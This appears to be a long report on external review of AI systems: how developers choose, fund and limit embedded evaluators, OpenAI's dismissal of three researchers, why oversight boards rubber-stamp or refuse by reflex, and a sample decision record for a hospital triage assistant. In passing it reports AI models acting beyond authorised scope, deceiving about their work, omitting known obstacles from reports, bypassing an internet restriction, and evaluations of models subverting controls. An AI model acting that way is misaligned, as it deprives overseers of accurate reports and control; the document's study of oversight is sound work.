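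The arrangement still leaves one conflict of interest, since a consultancy may hope to sell other services to the bank it is reviewing. But its report must satisfy the regulator rather than the bank. A hospital has no such legal power, though it can write much the same terms into its purchase contract, so that the vendor pays for the review while the hospital chooses the reviewer and writes the question.

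The leading AI developers choose their own external reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts are concerned about this at both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI can also reject individual reviewers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of four organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that each member of its team needs OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

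A company has good reason to vet reviewers who will see its unreleased models. But if it can reject them without explanation, it can keep out a persistent critic and call that a security decision. A board can prevent this by limiting the grounds for objection and having its own chair decide disputes.

### Who pays

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it reviews, but it has accepted other help from them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early, informal arrangements in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave it non-public access and computing credits. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which pays no fee but covers the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

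An evaluator that refuses a fee avoids the most obvious financial pressure. But if its research depends on access to unreleased models, it could lose that access by annoying the company that grants it. Donors can have interests too, so a board should ask an unpaid reviewer who funds it and whether those donors hold shares in AI companies.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a relationship with OpenAI that is closer to ordinary contract work. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's own staff will be the main readers of their findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a board should count it as part of the developer's own safety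 effort, not as outside evidence about it.

Few hospitals can find a competent reviewer who works unpaid. A group of hospitals could copy Gujarat's central pool, with each vendor paying a standard fee into a shared account before its review begins. A single hospital can collect the fee and pay the reviewer itself. In either case, the fee should not depend on the findings, and the reviewer should not sell other services to the vendor.

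### Who controls access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since provided this access in very different ways.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff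 to share information with these six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the programme as partly fulfilling the White House accord.

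Each review organisation works under its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo researchers will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes more of the limits on their access. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The table compares three of the arrangements.

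| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned |
| Systems and files | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints needed for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
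| Conversations with staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

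Critics say that OpenAI's scheme falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company approves team members, selects the staff they may meet and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. She told NPR that interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders have missed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

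Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of review and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

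Apollo may not need Slack access to find out whether a checkpoint tries to disable a monitor. But for a broader claim, such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", a missing log or an employee Apollo never meets could change the answer. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, so a safety committee should be ready for an inconclusive report.

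Under the terms of its work with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether the missing material was important to the review.

### Who controls publication

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. The post is still candid, but readers can't tell whether an earlier draft was harsher.

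Companies have a real interest in keeping some of this material secret, but information they regard as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them, and gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the withheld details.

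OpenAI's terms let it withhold more. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo has to leave it out. It can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

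OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded reviewer sees. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may well be the company's most capable models, so the public report could leave out the most important findings.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This makes the committee's own expertise more important, because its members may be the only people outside management who can compare the public report with the full one. They should ask what OpenAI removed and whether the removals would change a reader's conclusions.

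### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom press reports named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said in a statement in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* that an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures.

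The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

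Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang worried that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

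OpenAI answered the letter on October 9. In the reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also repeated the company's commitment to embedded assessors. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

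Employees might become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. The conversation rules could add to this caution. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so someone who wants to report a problem discreetly may decide not to.

The company could reduce the damage by giving staff a written list of what they may share with each reviewer and whom to ask when they are unsure. An oversight committee could also interview a few employees, without their managers present, after the reviewer leaves.

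### Can six people examine a laboratory?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way banking regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison makes the arrangement look weak. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and established procedures, while six people with an employee's access also have as much material to read as an employee does. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, hopes that other developers will copy it.

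The arithmetic supports Krell. Six people who each work 1,500 hours a year have 9,000 hours in total. If they only read transcripts, at ten minutes each, they would finish 54,000 in a year, and a large training run can produce far more. The Hugging Face investigation had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

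But six people can examine some claims well. For example, they can get a good estimate of how often a model misbehaves in a certain kind of task from a random sample of a few thousand transcripts, however many there are in total. The estimate is reliable only if the team samples from a complete set of logs, so it must be able to confirm that none are missing. Sampling is a poor way to find one serious incident or a hazard that nobody has identified. A board should therefore ask an embedded team for a list of the areas it did not examine, along with its findings, and press for more staff if that list grows.

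### Proposed laws and an industry standards body

New laws could take some of these decisions away from developers. California legislators have considered two approaches. One was a public register of AI auditors, which AB 1405 would have created in the version the Assembly passed in 2025. Auditors would have had to enrol and pay a fee before doing certain audits, and the public could have reported auditors' misconduct to the state. A register would help a hospital find candidates and look up complaints, but enrolling would not test an auditor's skill.

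SB 813, as introduced in the same year, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A certificate would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. They would have had a strong reason to seek review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's plants could choose an obliging auditor. Neither bill became law that year, and such bills often change, so a board should check the current text before relying on either.

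Illinois' SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also concern outside scrutiny of AI developers. A board's lawyer reading any such law should check who selects the reviewer, who can refuse access and who receives the full report. A law that requires an audit but leaves all three decisions to the developer does not make the reviewer any more independent.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and support developers that test models before release. In September, the companies were still considering whether it should also assess models itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier proposed a standards body backed by the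 US government, and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that companies should solve safety as an engineering problem.

If several AI developers founded a body that hired reviewers and paid them from a common fund, the reviewers would have less reason to please any one developer. They might still avoid findings that would embarrass all the founders. The body would be more credible if people from outside the industry held most of the seats on its board and its reviewers could publish without the founders' consent.

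### Contract clauses for a smaller board

A hospital doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can have a lawyer adapt the terms below, then put them in its purchase contract and add matching duties to its contract with the reviewer.

1. **Choice.** The committee will choose the reviewer and write the question. The vendor may object within five working days, in writing, and only because of a security risk or a conflict of interest. The committee's chair will decide.
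2. **Payment.** The vendor will pay a fixed fee to the hospital before the review starts, and the hospital will pay the reviewer. The amount will not depend on the findings. The reviewer will declare any work for the vendor or the model's developer in the past two years, and will accept none for a year afterwards.
3. **Access.** The vendor will supply the listed files and the exact version under review by an agreed date. If it is late, the committee's meeting will move back by the same number of days. The reviewer will report every request that the vendor refused and its effect on the conclusions.
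4. **Conversations.** The reviewer may speak to anyone who worked on the product, without a manager present. Before the review starts, the vendor will tell its staff in writing what they may not share. It will not penalise anyone for answering honestly within those limits.
5. **The full report.** The reviewer will send the complete report to the committee and the vendor on the same day. The vendor will have ten working days to reply, and the committee will receive the reply unedited.
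6. **Publication.** The hospital may publish the report after 30 days. The vendor may remove only patients' data, legally privileged material, trade secrets listed in advance and details that would help an attacker. The reviewer may mark each removal and say whether it weakens the published evidence.
7. **Back-checks.** The committee may have a second evaluator repeat up to a fifth of the tests or regrade the saved outputs. The first reviewer will not know in advance which ones.
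8. **Early end.** If the vendor stops the review, the reviewer will give the committee whatever it has found so far, and the committee will record who stopped the review and why.

A large vendor may refuse some of these terms, especially if the hospital is a small customer. Publication is the easiest term for the committee to give up, because it can still decide well if its own members read the full report. It could also accept a list of approved staff if the reviewer can add names. But if the vendor insists on choosing the reviewer and editing the report before the committee sees it, the committee should file the result with the vendor's own evidence and not count it as an external review.

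## Why boards rubber-stamp or block by reflex

An independent report helps a committee only if its members can weigh it against the vendor's reply. If they can't tell strong evidence from weak, applications will look much the same to them, and they will tend to give every applicant the same answer. Which answer they give depends largely on whether they expect more blame from applicants for delay or from the public for harm.

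A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is one the board should stop. Let *A* be the blame its members expect for a wrong approval and *R* the blame they expect for a wrong refusal. Members who want to minimise blame will approve when *qA* < (1 − *q*)*R*, which is the same as

*q* < *R*/(*A* + *R*).

Suppose the board should stop 10 of every 100 proposals. Members who learn nothing from the dossiers put *q*, the chance that a proposal should be stopped, at 10% every time. If a wrong approval brings five times as much blame as a wrong refusal, the cut-off for refusing is 1/6, or about 17%, and they approve all 100. If it brings twenty times as much, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%, and they refuse all 100.

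Suppose a skilled reviewer marks 16 dossiers as weak, and these include 8 of the 10 bad proposals. For each of these 16, *q* is 50%, and for each of the other 84 it is about 2%. Members who trust the reviewer will refuse the 16 and approve the 84 in both situations.

Psychologists have tested the part of this argument about blame. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people had to justify their judgements. People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to shift towards it. Those who did not know thought more carefully, provided that before deciding they learned they would have to explain themselves.

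Something similar may have happened in English child protection. In November 2008, newspapers and politicians blamed social workers for failing to save a toddler known as Baby P. Applications to take children into care rose by about 36% between the financial years 2008–09 and 2009–10, according to Cafcass, the family courts' advisory service. Families can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so agencies probably lowered their threshold for applying. The lower threshold may still have been better, since most of the guardians who represent children in these cases thought the applications were justified when Cafcass later asked them.

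Evidence of this kind from AI boards is lacking, so the argument is plausible but relies on evidence from other settings. It is also incomplete, because organisations with plenty of experts have approved things by default.

### How approval becomes automatic

For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and they had only one option to consider on 99% of them.

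Such a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the directors rubber-stamped proposals. Executives may drop proposals they expect to lose, and minutes can leave out arguments settled before the meeting. The directors also asked for more information on 8% of issues and took initiative on another 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive. The finding about single options is more useful to an AI board, because a hospital committee that can only accept or reject a triage assistant for the whole emergency department may never consider trying it on one shift.

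When papers arrive late, approval becomes more likely because members read whatever is shortest. If the hospital's 140-page dossier arrives the night before the meeting, most members will read the applicant's two-page argument that the risk is acceptable. Testers can run out of time too. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A board that receives results from such tests may not learn how little time the testers had.

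People also give too much weight to money already spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked participants to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor had just started selling a better one. If the company had already spent 90% of the budget, 85% of participants chose to spend the rest, but only 17% would put the same sum into the plane when no earlier spending was mentioned. The people running a hospital are likely to be influenced in the same way if they have paid for installation and trained sixty nurses before the committee meets. The committee should therefore see the proposal before anyone signs the contract.

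Members may also defer to one expert, which is often sensible because she is more likely to be right. A chair can spot excessive deference in the minutes if the expert asks every technical question and the vote always follows her opinion.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. About 1,500 people at the company did this work when the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The plane's new MCAS software could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Bad readings triggered the software on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

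The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The FAA's flight-test staff knew, but the information had not reached the engineers who needed it.

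The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2016 internal survey of Boeing's delegates. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the plane's rudder cables. Those specialists had the competence for effective challenge but lacked the influence.

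Delegation did not make the failure inevitable. Regulators have relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades, and a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the practice in 2020. But a regulator that delegates the checking still has to find out when the design changes. A hospital committee may likewise let the vendor run the tests, but it should hear from its own staff when the system is updated from version 2.3 to version 2.5.

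After the crashes, the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months and took over Boeing's job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new plane. This stricter approach fits the blame explanation, although by then the agency also had an obvious technical reason for it.

### Boards that companies went around

Some approvals never reach the board. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside ethics board to advise it on AI and policing technology. In spring 2022, a majority of the members voted against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans to put such drones in schools, without first submitting the new plan to the board. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations may have had some effect, but members who resign can't use that pressure again.

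OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that small tests had used an early version of the model before the board reviewed it.

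In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes a related problem at OpenAI, where Sam Altman told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked to see the evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. To discover this, she needed a written record of each decision and the right to ask for it, but no knowledge of machine learning.

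### How refusal becomes automatic

If the triage assistant tells a man with a heart attack to wait, his family will know that the committee approved the assistant. If the committee refuses a good assistant, some patients will wait longer than necessary, but nobody will be able to identify them. Members can therefore feel responsible for harm caused by an approval and hardly notice harm caused by a refusal.

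A frightened board may ask for proof that no practical test could provide. Suppose a member wants to be sure that the assistant will give too low a priority to fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the most urgent patients. By the rule of three, a trial would need 30,000 such patients without a miss. If the hospital sees 300 of them every eight weeks, the trial would last more than 15 years.

Nurses would fail that test too. Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California and estimated that staff had rated the patient's urgency too low in 3.3% of visits and too high in 28.9%. Those figures cover all patients, so the committee can't compare them directly with the assistant's misses among the most urgent patients. But the committee needs some estimate of how well its own nurses do, because refusing the assistant means relying on them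 alone.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might face, and that developers have to rely on narrower tests and observation. A board that rejects a model because its testing was not exhaustive would have to reject every model.

Repeated requests for more tests look more reasonable than outright refusal, but they can end in refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. If a safe system has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on any one test, the chance of at least one alarm in twenty independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A vendor can exploit the same effect by retrying until its product passes. A bad product with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A board should therefore count the tests and decide in advance how to combine their results.

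### Forty-three ethics boards and one study

Research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, have existed much longer than AI boards. Green, Lowery, Kowalski and Wyszewianski (2006) submitted the same observational study to the boards of 43 US veterans' hospitals and clinics. One board exempted it from review, although it did not qualify for exemption. Ten gave it a quick review, and 31 gave it a full review. The remaining board rejected it as too risky.

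Twelve boards asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals alone.

Some variation is reasonable, because hospitals serve different patients and boards may honestly disagree about risk. But these boards all reviewed the same study within one health system, so at least some must have been responding to something other than its dangers. The researchers could not observe the boards' motives, so the results are consistent with both fear of blame and confusion about the rules.

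### Delays and unapproved use

There is less evidence about how long AI committees take. In one of the better sources, Ramsay and colleagues (2025), from University College London and other institutions, evaluated an English programme to introduce AI tools for chest scans in 66 hospital trusts. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. Eighteen months after the contracts should have been in place, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools with patients. The causes included overworked clinicians, old computer systems and scepticism among staff. The evaluation does not isolate the time that review boards took, so it can't show that they were too cautious, but it does show that a committee's eight weeks may be a small part of a long wait.

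Staff who get tired of waiting for approval may stop asking for it. In a survey that Wolters Kluwer Health published in January 2026, about 40% of healthcare workers and administrators said they had come across unauthorised AI tools at work, and nearly 20% had used one. The most common reason was to work faster. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Blease and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 British family doctors and found that 20% had used generative AI in their practice, some of them to suggest diagnoses.

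Neither survey shows that slow committees caused this use, and some people would ignore a fast committee too. Still, refusing a tool doesn't remove the risk if nurses type patients' symptoms into a public chatbot instead. Six months after a refusal, the committee should survey staff anonymously about what they use instead. A department that used to submit ten proposals a year and now submits none is another warning sign.

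### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Some refusals are right, even if they annoy the applicant. In a reasoned refusal, the board identifies a defect, compares it with a standard that existed before the test, and says what would change its mind. A board that refuses by reflex could give the same response to almost any proposal.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had gone beyond its authorised scope without checking back and had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools when this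 could be unsafe, and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

These defects are specific, and there was a baseline to compare them with. OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations. But the press accounts don't identify the tests, give the scores or the cut-off, or name the person or body that made the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it alone.

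OpenAI also appears to have considered what it would lose by holding the model back, which a board that refuses by reflex seldom mentions. The new model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and the company had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain says that everything concerning safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

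The timing also fits a fear of blame. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and on September 20 a different model had bypassed a restriction on internet access during training. Another incident would have been very embarrassing. But the company announced the refusal a day before its annual developer conference, when it had good commercial reasons to show something new. Outsiders can't separate these motives, and the decision could have been correct whatever the motive.

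OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers it.

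There may be a good explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse on this measure, or OpenAI may have relied on better safeguards the second time. But without the earlier model's scores and the cut-off, nobody outside the company can tell whether the later model passed the same test or an easier one. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably thought its September refusal through but documented it badly. Its safety committee should be able to see both sets of results in one table, with the cut-off and the date it was set.

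### Matching the remedy to the cause

Telling a board that approves too easily to "be tougher" may just make it strict by reflex. It is better to find out why it approves so easily.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late papers | Members discuss only the summary | Papers arrive ten days ahead, or the item moves to the next meeting |
| Dependence on the applicant's engineers | Only the applicant can answer technical questions | An independent reviewer and a partial rerun |
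| Sunk costs | Someone mentions the money already spent | Criteria fixed before the purchase and before the test |
| Deference to one expert | Nobody else asks about the evidence | Members write down their views first, and the minutes record dissent |
| Fear of blame for harm | The reason for refusal would fit any proposal | Written reasons that also cover the harm of refusing |
| Endless requests for tests | The third request has nothing to do with the first | A statement of which result would lead to which decision |
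| An all-or-nothing choice | Members would accept a small trial but have no way to vote for it | Conditional or staged approval with an end date |
| A refusal that nobody can question | Applicants stop applying | Appeal to people who did not vote |

Some of these remedies have evidence behind them, mostly from outside AI. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to stop people putting more money into a failing choice. Business students were less inclined to do so if they expected others to judge how they had made the decision rather than how it turned out. Setting a minimum target in advance also helped. So a hospital's directors should ask whether the committee followed its own criteria, and avoid punishing it for every bad outcome or delay.

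Fixed criteria may also have changed the results of medical research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

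Laboratory experiments suggest that dissent helps groups make better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose the best job candidate when each member had different information. Groups that disagreed at first chose better than groups that initially agreed on the wrong person, even when no member had initially preferred the right one. Appointing a devil's advocate may help less. In experiments by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), groups thought of more original solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played that role. A chair should therefore find a member who has doubts and ask that person to speak first.

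Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that medicines US regulators approved in the two months before a decision deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The regulators disputed the data. If the finding is right, a fixed decision date can push a board into approving whatever it is reviewing, so a board should set a deadline for receiving the papers and postpone the meeting if they are late.

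OpenAI used staged approval for GPT-6 Astra, planning to give the model's advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Staged approval limits the damage from a wrong decision, but people can easily forget the conditions. US drug regulators approve some medicines early on condition that the company completes a further trial. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those were past their planned completion date. A condition works better if the approval ends automatically when the applicant misses it.

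The other remedies have sensible arguments behind them but have had little testing on AI boards. Janssen proposes a standard decision record and asks for an "observable condition" that would show each assumption to be false. He also suggests an experiment in which boards would review an AI strategy with and without these materials. Until somebody runs that experiment, a hospital can try the idea on its own committee, using test dossiers whose right answers it already knows. Appeals are the least tested remedy. They could correct wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals if nurses and patient representatives could appeal approvals and vendors could appeal refusals.

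### A decision record for the triage assistant

The one-page record below is written as if the silent trial and the external review were complete. All its results are invented. The words in italics are grades from Janssen's scale.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve in stages. Five members for, two against. |
| System and use | Version 2.5, for adults at the front desk. A nurse confirms every proposal. The assistant may not read referral letters. |
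| Criterion, set before the trial | The 95% upper limit on misses among the most urgent patients must be under 5%. |
| Main evidence | In the silent trial, the assistant placed 5 of 300 of these patients too low (1.7%, upper limit about 4%): *tested*. |
| Weak evidence | The vendor expects busy nurses to catch wrong proposals: *asserted*. Effect on waiting times: *unknown*. |
| Reasons | The result meets the criterion. Excluding letters closes the route that worked best for the red team. A small start limits the harm if nurses accept bad proposals. |
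| Harm of refusing | Nurses would continue without a second opinion. We do not know how many delays this would cause. |
| Conditions | Weekday day shifts only, for 12 weeks. The vendor tells us before it changes the model, and we repeat the tests. |
| Dissent | The senior nurse and the patient representative voted against. The trial took place in a quiet season, and tired nurses may accept proposals unread. |
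| What would make us stop | Two of the most urgent patients wait too long because a nurse accepted a wrong proposal. |
| What would make us extend | In a simulated busy shift, nurses correct at least 45 of 50 wrong proposals. |
| Responsibility and dates | The medical director can switch the assistant off. Papers are due in week 9 and we meet in week 11. Approval ends after week 12 unless we renew it. |
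| Appeal | Within 20 working days, by the vendor or any member of staff, with new evidence or an error in this record. Two people who did not vote decide. |

The simulated shift tests a specific worry raised by the two members who voted against the assistant. The silent trial could not address it because nurses never saw the assistant's proposals. By writing the worry down, the committee turned it into a test with a pass mark that the digital services team can run before week 9.

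The same form works for a refusal. If the committee had only the vendor's original results, with 6 misses among 50 patients, the decision would be "defer" and the last few entries would matter most to the vendor. It would learn from them that it needed results from a few hundred of the most urgent patients, with an upper limit under 5%. If it came back with those results and the committee then asked for something unrelated, the vendor could cite the record in an appeal.

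## Measuring a board's wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A decision record shows outsiders why a committee approved the triage assistant, but not how often the committee decides such cases correctly. Directors who want to know that tend to ask for the approval rate, which doesn't measure it. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are unsound and a board approves 90. The board may have refused exactly the 10 unsound proposals, or it may have approved all 10 and refused 10 good ones. The approval rate is 90% in both cases.

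Comparing boards' approval rates doesn't help much either. A board that approves 60% of proposals may be more cautious than one that approves 90%, may be worse at reading evidence, or may receive weaker proposals. Similarly, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) point out in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that researchers usually attribute differences between doctors' or judges' decisions to preferences, when skill differs too. Their method for separating skill from preferences relies on cases reaching each person more or less at random, but proposals don't reach review boards that way. Boards can instead be tested on dossiers whose right answers are already known.

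### How likely a fault must be before the board refuses

To score a test, the board has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let *H* be the loss from approving an unsound deployment, *B* the benefit lost by refusing a sound one, and *p* the probability that the proposal is unsound. Approving has an expected loss of *pH*, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. By the same algebra as in the calculation of blame, the board should refuse when

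*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

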